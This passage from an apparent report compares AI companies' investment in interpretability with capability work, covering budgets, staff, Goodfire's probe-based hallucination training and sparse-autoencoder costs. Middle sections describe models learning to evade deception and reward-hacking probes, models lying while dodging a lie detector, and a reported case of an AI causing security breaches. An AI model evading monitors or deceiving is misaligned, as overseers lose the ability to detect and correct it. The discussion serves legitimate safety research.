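Anthropic's $8.95 billion covers more than capability research, so it can't be compared directly with spending on interpretability. More than a quarter of it paid for answering customers' questions, which is neither kind of research. The remaining $5.93 billion includes whatever computing power the company's interpretability team used, along with every other safety experiment run on its chips. According to the filing, Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it does not disclose how it decides to divide it.

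Even Anthropic might struggle to separate its spending on interpretability from its spending on capability. When it trains a new model, it gets both a product to sell and the object that its interpretability researchers study. Counting none of the training cost as interpretability spending makes the research look cheap by leaving out the model it depends on, but there is no obvious rule for deciding how much to count. Internal use of Claude is also hard to classify, because an engineer may use it to improve a training program in the morning and to write code for a probe in the afternoon.

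Many safety techniques are also part of making the product. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it made chatbots much more helpful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives this example and concludes that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

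Some of what a company gives up for safety never appears as safety spending. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. The delay may have cost the company sales, but accountants don't record lost sales as a safety expense. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing because it wants to sound normal to investors. If so, outsiders who rely on the filing will underestimate what the company gives up.

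The commitments are even harder to divide because most of them pay for capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver, and Anthropic can decide later whether to use it for customers, training or research. The totals do show the scale of the resources that interpretability researchers compete for. One per cent of the $5.93 billion would be about $59 million in six months, though interpretability may have received several times that amount or a small fraction of it.

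### Counting the people

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) writes that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, but did not define "safety role".

Estimates of safety staff depend heavily on who is counted. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200, while the forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates 15. Hiring in the months between the two estimates probably explains little of this thirteenfold gap. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* aims to count people who work full time on advancing technical safety research or interpretability. The count of 200 probably also includes people who enforce rules against misuse, test products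 before release or write policy. Many of them do work that matters for safety, but it doesn't make the inside of a model easier to understand.

The forum post estimates that 604 people worked in technical AI safety worldwide in 2025, 122 of them (20%) at organisations it labels "interpretability". These include Anthropic, with 40 people, and Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, with 29. Because the post gives each organisation a single label, it counts all of Anthropic's technical safety staff as interpretability researchers, including those who work on something else, and counts DeepMind's interpretability team as miscellaneous safety research. The true number of interpretability researchers could therefore be higher or lower than 122.

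The post's author describes its figures as intuitive guesses. One reader was surprised at how few people the post assigned to Anthropic and DeepMind, and the author agreed that those numbers might be too low, because many staff work on safety only part of the time. Another reader noticed that the author kept revising estimates for past years upwards, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. Even if doubled, the total would be about 1,200 people worldwide.

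The growth rate of safety staff may matter more than their current number. According to the post, technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year. A reader who compared this with other data suggested that capability research staff grew by 30% to 40% a year. If both rates are right, the number of capability researchers per safety researcher rises by 7% to 16% a year.

A fall in safety staff's share of all employees is weaker evidence of a shift towards capability research, because AI companies are hiring many salespeople. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classified the roles that companies advertised in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research of every kind made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. If a company with 200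 safety staff grows from 4,000 employees to 8,000 by hiring only salespeople, safety falls from 5% of its staff to 2.5%, but the balance between its safety and capability researchers doesn't change. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that adverts show what a company wants to add rather than what it has, and that one advert may lead to ten hires or none.

### Counting the papers

Research papers are easier to check than headcounts because anyone can read them. Delaney and colleagues searched company websites and a large preprint archive and found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the category that fitted it best. Better use of human feedback was the largest category, at 39%, followed by mechanistic interpretability at 24%. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, but Delaney and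 colleagues give the total as 19 in one place and 17 in another.

Interpretability was one of the larger areas of published safety research, with 24% of the papers, but it probably makes up a smaller share of the safety work itself. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies can publish interpretability research with little risk, whereas a paper on defending models against attack may help attackers. The count also doesn't measure spending, and it leaves out capability research, so it can't show how companies divide their effort between capability and interpretability.

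Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 969 papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind, compared with 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic, after adjusting for shared authorship. These counts are not a reliable measure of how much research each company does. According to the paper, DeepMind may now be withholding research for competitive reasons.

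Counts of the whole field avoid some of these problems, though they mix company and university research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted at ten major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second pass confirmed the safety and ethics papers and sorted them by subject. Safety rose from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years, 761 (35%) were mainly about interpretability, or 1.1% of all the papers examined.

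The study examined whether safety research addresses racial harm, but its figures are useful here because Silva checked the sorting in several ways. A second language model agreed with 98% of the first model's decisions about whether to keep a paper for closer reading. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper, though some of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

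Narrower counts also show rapid growth. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three conferences in 2025, 3.7 times as many as in 2024, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027.

### Whether research on reliability counts as safety

Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly. To count, a paper had to be about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse or loss of human control. Silva put research on making ordinary models more reliable or explaining them in a separate class. Other researchers who classified papers from many of the same conferences counted both subjects as safety and arrived at a larger category.

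It is reasonable either to count reliability research as safety work or to leave it out. A method that tells a hospital when its image classifier is likely to be wrong makes AI safer in the everyday sense. It may also be useful for more powerful systems, since developers want to know when any model is likely to fail. But if all reliability work counts as safety, a company can report a large safety budget that goes mostly to fixing faults its customers complain about, many of which it would have fixed anyway.

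It is just as unclear what counts as interpretability research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports 1,963 publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" for 2024 in one large database, while a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23. The two searches may have used different databases, and a paper can study a model's internal workings without using the phrase. Even so, counting all explainable AI makes the field look far larger and more established than counting only papers that use the newer term. Much of the older work shows which parts of the input influenced a model's decision, which can be useful to a loan applicant but doesn't explain how the model computed that decision.

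The narrower definitions are more informative for a comparison with capability, because the dispute is about whether developers understand the models that are advancing fastest. These definitions exclude some relevant work, though, and a company could relabel projects to fit them to look more committed.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, grades AI companies' practices rather than counting their resources. Its AI Safety Index for winter 2025 assessed eight companies on 35 indicators. The EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Culture* reports that none scored higher than C+ overall or higher than D on existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grades, followed by Google DeepMind. The grades reflect the institute's judgement of whether companies are prepared,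 and a company could improve its grade through better policies without hiring any interpretability researchers.

### Whether a small share is too small

Interpretability is probably a small part of what AI companies do on any of these measures, but that doesn't mean it gets too little. Suppose a company's interpretability team used 2% of the $1.20 billion in the table for the first half of 2025, or $24 million, and then doubled its use within a year. Its share would fall to 0.8% because the rest grew faster. The team would be worse off if understanding the newer models took five times as much computing power, but not if it took twice as much.

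More money would also do little good if the field lacked ideas about how to use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what a successful result in interpretability would look like. A company that doubled its team now might get twice as many papers on methods that turn out not to work. Delaney and colleagues think the subject suits universities because much of the research doesn't need the largest models. If they are right, some of the most useful work may need little computing power from the companies.

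For comparison, the forum post puts the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 researchers and Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine at about 2,000, figures that came from a chatbot with web search. These projects suggest that a few thousand talented people can sometimes solve a major technical problem, but both had an advantage that interpretability lacks. Geneticists knew what a complete genome would consist of, and vaccine researchers could run a trial to see whether their product worked.

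Evidence from OpenAI suggests that money can still be the limit. The Superalignment team had well-known researchers and a list of experiments but, by several accounts, too few chips. Anthropic also says that its customers want more computing power than it has. It may take many failed experiments to tell whether an idea for a new method is good, and those experiments need chips. "Ideas or money" is therefore partly a false choice, since a team with more computing power can test more ideas.

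A shortage of researchers may be harder to fix than a shortage of computing power or money. *Unboxing the Black Box* says that taking apart a complex model requires a lot of expertise and effort, and suggests this is one reason the field has stayed small. A company willing to pay can rent more chips within months, but a new researcher may need years of training. One reader of the forum post argued that it would be much worse to put too few resources into safety than too many. That argument is stronger for training people than for buying chips, because a company that discovers in 2028 that it has too few interpretability researchers can't quickly make up for not having trained them in 2026.

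## When understanding a model also improves or sells it

Companies would more readily give interpretability researchers more chips if the research earned money. It could do so by helping engineers see what a model has learned in training, letting users adjust a model's behaviour, supplying explanations that the law requires, extracting scientific knowledge from models, or suggesting better designs for future ones. Where this works, capability and interpretability don't have to compete. But research that makes models better or cheaper to train could also speed up the development of the systems it is supposed to explain.

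Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up whose main business is interpretability, is a good test of these hopes. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. It is building a platform that lets customers examine a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in use, and it names Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic among its partners. The sum is large for a small field, but Anthropic spent about as much on computing and infrastructure every three days in the first half of 2026.

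### Debugging what a model learns

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, describes ordinary training as guesswork in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, hoping the tests catch everything important. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he proposes using interpretability to see what each example would teach the model, and then choosing which of those things it learns.

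McGrath gives the example of texts with arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate. Training on many of them improves the model's arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. With a sparse autoencoder, a developer can break the training update into features and see both effects. Deleting the pirate features from the update doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent pirate talk. McGrath says other algorithms can keep only the arithmetic, though he admits that developers could solve this toy problem without interpretability.

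Goodfire's most detailed evidence concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, describe how they retrained Gemma 3 12B, one of Google DeepMind's open-weight models. They all work at Goodfire, so this is the company's own result. To check the facts in a long answer, another model normally has to search the web, which is expensive. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a sample of answers, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. The system works as follows:

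1. One probe marks each factual claim in an answer, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false.
2. If the chance is high, the system asks the model whether to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. During training, further probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.
4. In use, the model drafts up to 32 responses to each suspect claim, and the system inserts the best one into the answer.

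Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on scoring over the first 300 training steps. They estimate that Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from retraining. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections fixing or withdrawing false claims. The funding announcement's statement that Goodfire used reinforcement learning to cut hallucinations "by half" is therefore easy to misread. A customer who ran the retrained model without the probes would see only about 10% fewer hallucinations. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, produced roughly 31% fewer.

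The results also call for caution because the probes missed 44% of the retrained model's hallucinations, and because Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers. Benchmark scores hardly changed. The method seems to have made the model more reliable without making it better at mathematics or general knowledge, but customers pay for reliability too.

### Steering and legally required explanations

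Users can also steer a finished model by turning its features up or down. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described a Goodfire demonstration in 2025 in which users painted concepts onto a canvas and an image model generated a matching picture. Steering gives finer control than a written request in cases like this, but for many other purposes a customer can change the prompt, which takes almost no effort.

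Some organisations are legally required to explain their decisions, which creates a commercial case for interpretability. VentureBeat gives the example of a bank that uses a language model and must tell a customer why it refused a loan. Current interpretability methods are poorly suited to this. The bank needs a reason for every applicant it turns down, but circuit tracing gives satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts. The bank could instead make the decision with a simpler model whose workings are easy to follow.

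Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He pointed out that many of the most effective safety techniques, such as filtering answers, don't involve looking inside the model. His argument also weakens the commercial case for interpretability, since customers can observe whether a model behaves reliably.

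### Scientific knowledge from a model

A model trained on scientific data may pick up patterns that no scientist has noticed. In an early demonstration that people can learn from what a model has picked up, McGrath and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero program and taught them to a grandmaster.

Goodfire has since studied Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente built to analyse DNA and the chemical marks on it. Prima Mente uses it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, one kind of chemical mark. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's diagnostic performance, and that all nine closely tracked fragment length.

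Goodfire's researchers then built a much simpler classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates. They trained it on data from 81 people and tested it on data from 25 people in a separate study. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, was 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier based on methylation scored 0.55, and one that combined fragment length with earlier kinds of measurement scored 0.84.

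The company calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The evidence is too weak to support that description. The test included only 25 people, and its 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length, 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation), so it can't firmly establish that fragment length is the better signal. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Prima Mente is following patients over time, according to the trade publication GEN.

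If the finding holds up, interpretability will have helped biologists choose which of many possible signals to test first. This may be the safest way for the field to earn money, because a better blood test doesn't make a frontier language model more capable. But this work also reveals little about what a language model is doing, unless the tools it produces work on language models too.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

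In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during this period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

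The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives more details from the report. A senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making another commercial arrangement. The companies didn't agree on a sale. Goodfire's management thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Some of its researchers will instead work inside OpenAI under a partnership.

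The price comes from unnamed sources, and one manager's suggestion is not a formal bid. Still, the timing suggests that OpenAI valued interpretability mainly as a way to find out what had gone wrong. After a breach, a company may have to pause training until it understands the cause, so a tool that shortens the investigation could be very valuable even if it doesn't raise benchmark scores.

The talks also cast doubt on an assurance that McGrath gave earlier in the year. In a forum discussion, *themanxloiner's shortform*, he called it "highly unlikely" that leading AI developers would be Goodfire's main customers. He thought they would be "terrible customers", because each would want exclusive rights and could easily learn to do the work itself. A critic replied that an acquisition was more likely. By November, OpenAI had raised the possibility of acquiring Goodfire, whose reported reason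 for staying independent was the chance to sell to several developers. However, McGrath had already said that Goodfire might sell them monitoring tools, or alignment techniques that brought "a small but bounded capabilities uplift".

### Whether interpretability speeds up capability

Researchers have worried for years that better knowledge of how models work would help developers build stronger ones. In a 2023 forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended judging each piece of work separately. They suggested that researchers share findings that have high potential to advance capability only with a small trusted group at first, and publish the rest widely.

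The induction head is a well-known example of such a finding. Induction heads are parts of a transformer, the standard design for language models. They look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Anthropic's researchers described how they work and argued that they help a model learn from its prompt. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues turned the idea into a test for rival designs that process long texts with less computation. The existing rivals did badly, so the team designed one called H3, which passed the test and came close to a transformer at predicting text. Later designs, including Mamba, built on H3.

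Interpretability contributed to capability research here by helping researchers find the weakness, but it did not supply the new design. Simple memory tests might have exposed the same problem. The effect of interpretability also looks small compared with that of computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, and buying more chips did not require any discovery about how models work internally.

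Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, doubts that developers will soon use model internals to train frontier models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that doing so would complicate highly optimised training systems, so companies would do it only for large gains. One commenter replied that the changes would take "at most a few days". In the same discussion, Nanda guessed that a developer would pay Goodfire no more than about $25 million for such research, because the developer could rediscover the methods itself. OpenAI reportedly suggested a figure 200 times higher, though that was for the whole company.

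The effect could grow if methods like Goodfire's work on other tasks. Reinforcement learning has been most successful where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A probe that scored harder-to-check work at about a ninetieth of the usual cost could help developers train models on many more tasks. So far, Prasad and colleagues have demonstrated the method only on hallucinations in one mid-sized model.

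### How training can ruin a probe

Training on interpretability signals can also undermine interpretability. A developer might train a model to lower a deception probe's score, *w·a + c*, where *a* is the model's activations. The model could lower the score by becoming more honest, but training could instead shift the activations from *a* to *a − kw*, where *k* is positive. This lowers the score by *k* times the squared length of *w* and leaves the components of *a* perpendicular to *w* unchanged. If the model can represent the deception in those components, it can keep deceiving with a low score, and the probe will no longer detect it.

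Critics call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique", and *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises this objection to Goodfire's plans. The post also says that McGrath's proposal to choose which parts of an update to apply may differ from penalising a model's "bad thoughts", but leaves open whether the difference matters.

A probe can also fail because training changes something unrelated to the problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Probes that averaged the activations, or read only those for the last word, were very sensitive to answer length. As answers grew longer during training, the model easily evaded them. The researchers switched to a probe that gives more weight to the most suspicious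 passages, and whose score depended much less on length.

### Experiments with lie detectors and refitted probes

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when training with a lie detector makes a model honest. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a detector on 5% of it. For the rest, they simulated human raters who preferred a lie unless the detector caught it. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer earned 1, and a detected lie lost 1.

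These scores help explain the results. If the detector catches a share *p* of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average of *2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p* points, which is less than the 1 point for honesty when *p* is above a third. But a model that learns which lies escape the detector can earn the full 2 points. The danger depends on how well the detector works and how much freedom the model has to search for lies the detector misses.

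Cundy and Gleave's results fit this reasoning. When the model tried out its own answers during training, some versions ended up lying more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. When the model learned only from a fixed dataset, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Most experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to be honest, so the percentages may not hold for other models.

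*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, reports more encouraging results. They took a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests and trained it against probes for harmfulness. With fixed probes, the model learned to satisfy them but stayed harmful. Updating the probes after each training step made its answers much less harmful, and the version the researchers selected kept at least 95% of its performance on general tests. In another experiment, updated deception probes made a 14-billion-parameter model more honest. Probes trained afterwards could detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as probes could before the training.

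The improved behaviour was sometimes strange. When prompted for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama model produced a recipe for chicken fajitas, with an explanation that a "bomb" was a delicious dish. The answer was harmless, but a developer would probably prefer a refusal.

The experiment also counts against one of Nanda's intuitions. He worried more about updating probes during training than about leaving them unchanged, because repeated updates might teach a model to represent things in ways that no probe could read. In these small models that didn't happen, and only the unchanged probes failed. Nanda had called his view a guess that needed testing, and it might still hold for a larger model trained for longer.

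### Whether developers can do it safely

Goodfire protects its scoring probes by running them on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads what the model in training has written. The model in training can't lower its score by changing its own activations, since the probes don't run on them. Prasad and colleagues found that the scoring probes still worked on the retrained model's activations. The protection is incomplete because the model could learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. Cundy and Gleave's detector also ran on the original model, and some of their models learned to evade it.

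Nanda thinks people are applying a double standard. All training pushes a model towards an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations. He also argues that interpretability includes many tools, so if training defeats a simple probe, a more complex one may still work.

McGrath proposes a similar division of labour, in which developers would use quick methods such as sparse autoencoders during training and keep slower, more thorough ones for a final examination. He concedes that this solution is hypothetical and that methods resting on the same assumptions could fail together. He says he would endorse using such training on a frontier model only if researchers found a strong solution to this problem.

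One commenter on Nanda's post expects companies to be less patient and to use any method that appears to stop reward hacking, unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem. Such hiding would be hard to notice. Cundy and Gleave could count the lies their models told because every question in their dataset came with the facts needed to check the answer. A developer training a frontier model on real work often lacks those facts. If its deception probe stopped flagging responses, the developer would have to work out whether the model had become honest or had learned to evade the probe.

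## What it costs to map the inside of a larger model

A developer who no longer trusts a deception probe may want a list of everything the model represents, including things nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main attempt to produce such a list. They cost far more than probes, and larger models need larger SAEs.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE covers one point in a network, such as the output of the middle layer. At that point the network produces *d* activations for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Training an SAE with a dictionary of *m* features takes five steps:

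1. Researchers run the model on billions of tokens of text and save the activations, *x*, for each token.
2. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, multiplies *x* by a grid of *m × d* weights, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives *m* feature strengths, *f*.
3. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds them up, which gives a reconstruction, *x̂*.
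4. The training program calculates a loss, a number that is high when the reconstruction is poor or uses too many features.
5. The program shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with more tokens.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a loss that simplifies to this when every direction has length 1:

*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)*

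The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features on every token, and no single feature would have to mean anything.

The penalty also makes feature strengths too low. Suppose the correct strength of a feature is 2 and no other feature is active. The SAE then chooses the strength *f* that minimises *(2 − f)² + λf*, which is *f = 2 − λ/2*. If *λ* is 1, the feature gets a strength of 1.5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features on each token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gave each feature a threshold below which it counts as zero, and penalised the number of active features instead of their strengths.

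### The price of a bigger dictionary

The encoder and decoder each contain *m × d* weights, so an SAE has about *2dm* parameters. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4, but for a model with 8,192 activations at each point and a dictionary of 16 million features, the number of parameters is:

*2 × 8,192 × 16,000,000 ≈ 262 billion*

An SAE of this size has nearly ten times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, the largest of Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models, and it covers only one point in the network. Researchers studying three points in each of 100 layers would need 300 such SAEs.

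Templeton and colleagues explain that the computation needed to train an SAE is proportional to its number of features, *m*, multiplied by the number of training steps. Larger SAEs also need more text. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before they stopped improving grew roughly as *m* to the power 0.65. Computation would therefore grow roughly as *m* to the power 1.65, so doubling the number of features takes about 3 times as much computation, and multiplying it by ten takes about 45 times as much. Gao and colleagues expect the token trend to break at some size, because each feature would otherwise get almost no examples to learn from. Very large SAEs could therefore need even more computation than the trend implies.

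### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to images of it, although the dictionaries were trained only on text.

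Amodei's figure of over 30 million features presumably comes from the largest dictionary, but about 65% of that dictionary's features were "dead", meaning they did not respond to any of 10 million sample tokens. Gao and colleagues put the number of live features at 12 million. A few of the dead features may represent concepts too rare to appear in the sample. In the 4-million-feature dictionary, 35% were dead, so the largest dictionary was eight times larger but had only about four times as many live features.

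OpenAI had more success with its 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, in which only 7% of the features were dead. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a term to the loss that trained dead features to explain some of the remaining error. They trained the SAE on 40 billion tokens from a point five-sixths of the way through the network.

To test how much the dictionary captured, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at that point with the reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting those activations to zero. That measure is too generous, because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

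The 10% figure helps compare interpretability with capability because developers improve their models partly by training them with more computation. Substituting the reconstruction lowered GPT-4's performance by about as much as a tenfold increase in computation raises it. The dictionary may therefore miss much of what separates a frontier model from an older one, although the lost performance need not come from the same abilities that extra training adds.

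### Diminishing returns

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance, *u*, that an SAE for GPT-4 leaves unexplained when it has *m* features and uses *k* of them on each token:

*u = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)*

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on *m*. The table applies the formula to SAEs with 32 active features per token and uses the power of 1.65 to estimate the computation needed.

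| Features in the dictionary | Variance unexplained | Computation, relative to 1 million features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 1 |
| 16 million | 30% | about 100 |
| 1 billion | 25% | about 90,000 |
| No limit | 20% | – |

Going from 16 million features to a billion would take about 900 times as much computation and explain only another 5% of the variance. The estimate for a billion is rough, because the largest dictionary Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million features. Allowing more active features per token also reduces the unexplained variance. With 128 active, the formula gives 23% unexplained for 16 million features. But researchers then have more features to interpret for every token, and Gao and colleagues found that simple descriptions fitted those features less well. Some of the unexplained variance may also be noise, which researchers don't need to interpret.

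Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family. With the number of active features fixed, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly. This is direct evidence that SAEs' task gets harder as models grow. However, larger dictionaries generally did better on the researchers' tests of feature quality, and the researchers thought that an SAE divided into specialised parts could take much less compute to train.

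### Gemma Scope and the cost of covering every layer

Anthropic's and OpenAI's dictionaries each covered one point in a model. To follow a computation from start to finish, researchers need features at every layer. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It covered three points in every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. Together, the SAEs had more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap.

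Each SAE took fairly little computation to train. An SAE with 131,000 features could process 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips, so its full training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day. But the whole set took over 20% as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the total at about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the computation used to generate some of that model's training data.

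Storage was another large expense. The 9-billion-parameter model produces about 3,600 activations per token at each point in the model, and each activation takes up four bytes, so 8 billion tokens fill over 100 terabytes per point. The project stored about 22,000 terabytes in all. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as running the model again.

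Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and required about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the first version. Some of its tools span several layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that these need so many computing resources because each feature has a separate set of output weights for every layer it can affect. A 20-layer model has 210 pairs of layers to connect, counting each layer's connection to itself, and a 40-layer model has 820. Efficient code can make the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of that number.

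The team trained versions that span every layer only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It also trained a different tool, which covers just four layers, for all five models. Cost can evidently limit a Google project, at least one that releases its results for free.

Using a finished dictionary takes much less compute than training one. *HalluSAE* (2026) used Gemma Scope's dictionaries for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B to detect hallucinations, with eight gaming graphics cards. Training may also come to need less compute. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes training dictionaries of up to 524,000 features on at most 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma Scope used for that size. Training on fewer tokens is only an improvement if the resulting features are as good.

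A developer also has to pay again for each new model it releases, because an SAE fits the activations of one particular model. Closely related models cost less. McDougall and colleagues adapted their dictionaries to the chat versions of Gemma 3 with some further training instead of starting again.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept was in the text, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a feature for it. This is a problem for safety research, because a developer may care most about something the model almost never does, such as sabotaging its own tests.

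Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. If he is right, most are still unmapped. The 12 million live features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is not a small model, would be 1.2% of a billion. But a model might not contain a definite number of concepts.

The features in a dictionary also depend on how researchers train it. A feature in a small dictionary may split into several more specific features in a larger dictionary. Two SAEs of the same size can learn different features, because each starts from random weights and the loss doesn't require them to learn the same ones. Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs trained from different random starts, which lets researchers check which features recur. A feature that appears in only one run may still help predict behaviour, but it is harder to argue that the model uses it as a unit.

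The sparsity penalty can also distort features. If a dictionary has one feature for cities and another for Paris, using both on the word "Paris" incurs a larger penalty than using one, so training may build the idea of a city into the Paris feature and leave the city feature inactive on that word. Someone who relied on the city feature would then miss Paris. Researchers call this feature absorption.

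In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were all known. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features, which shows that an SAE can miss most of the true features even under controlled conditions. We can't infer from this figure what share of a language model's features an SAE finds, because real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial data.

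### Building an attribution graph

A complete dictionary would only list a model's features. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to show how those features produce a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues build an "attribution graph" in several stages.

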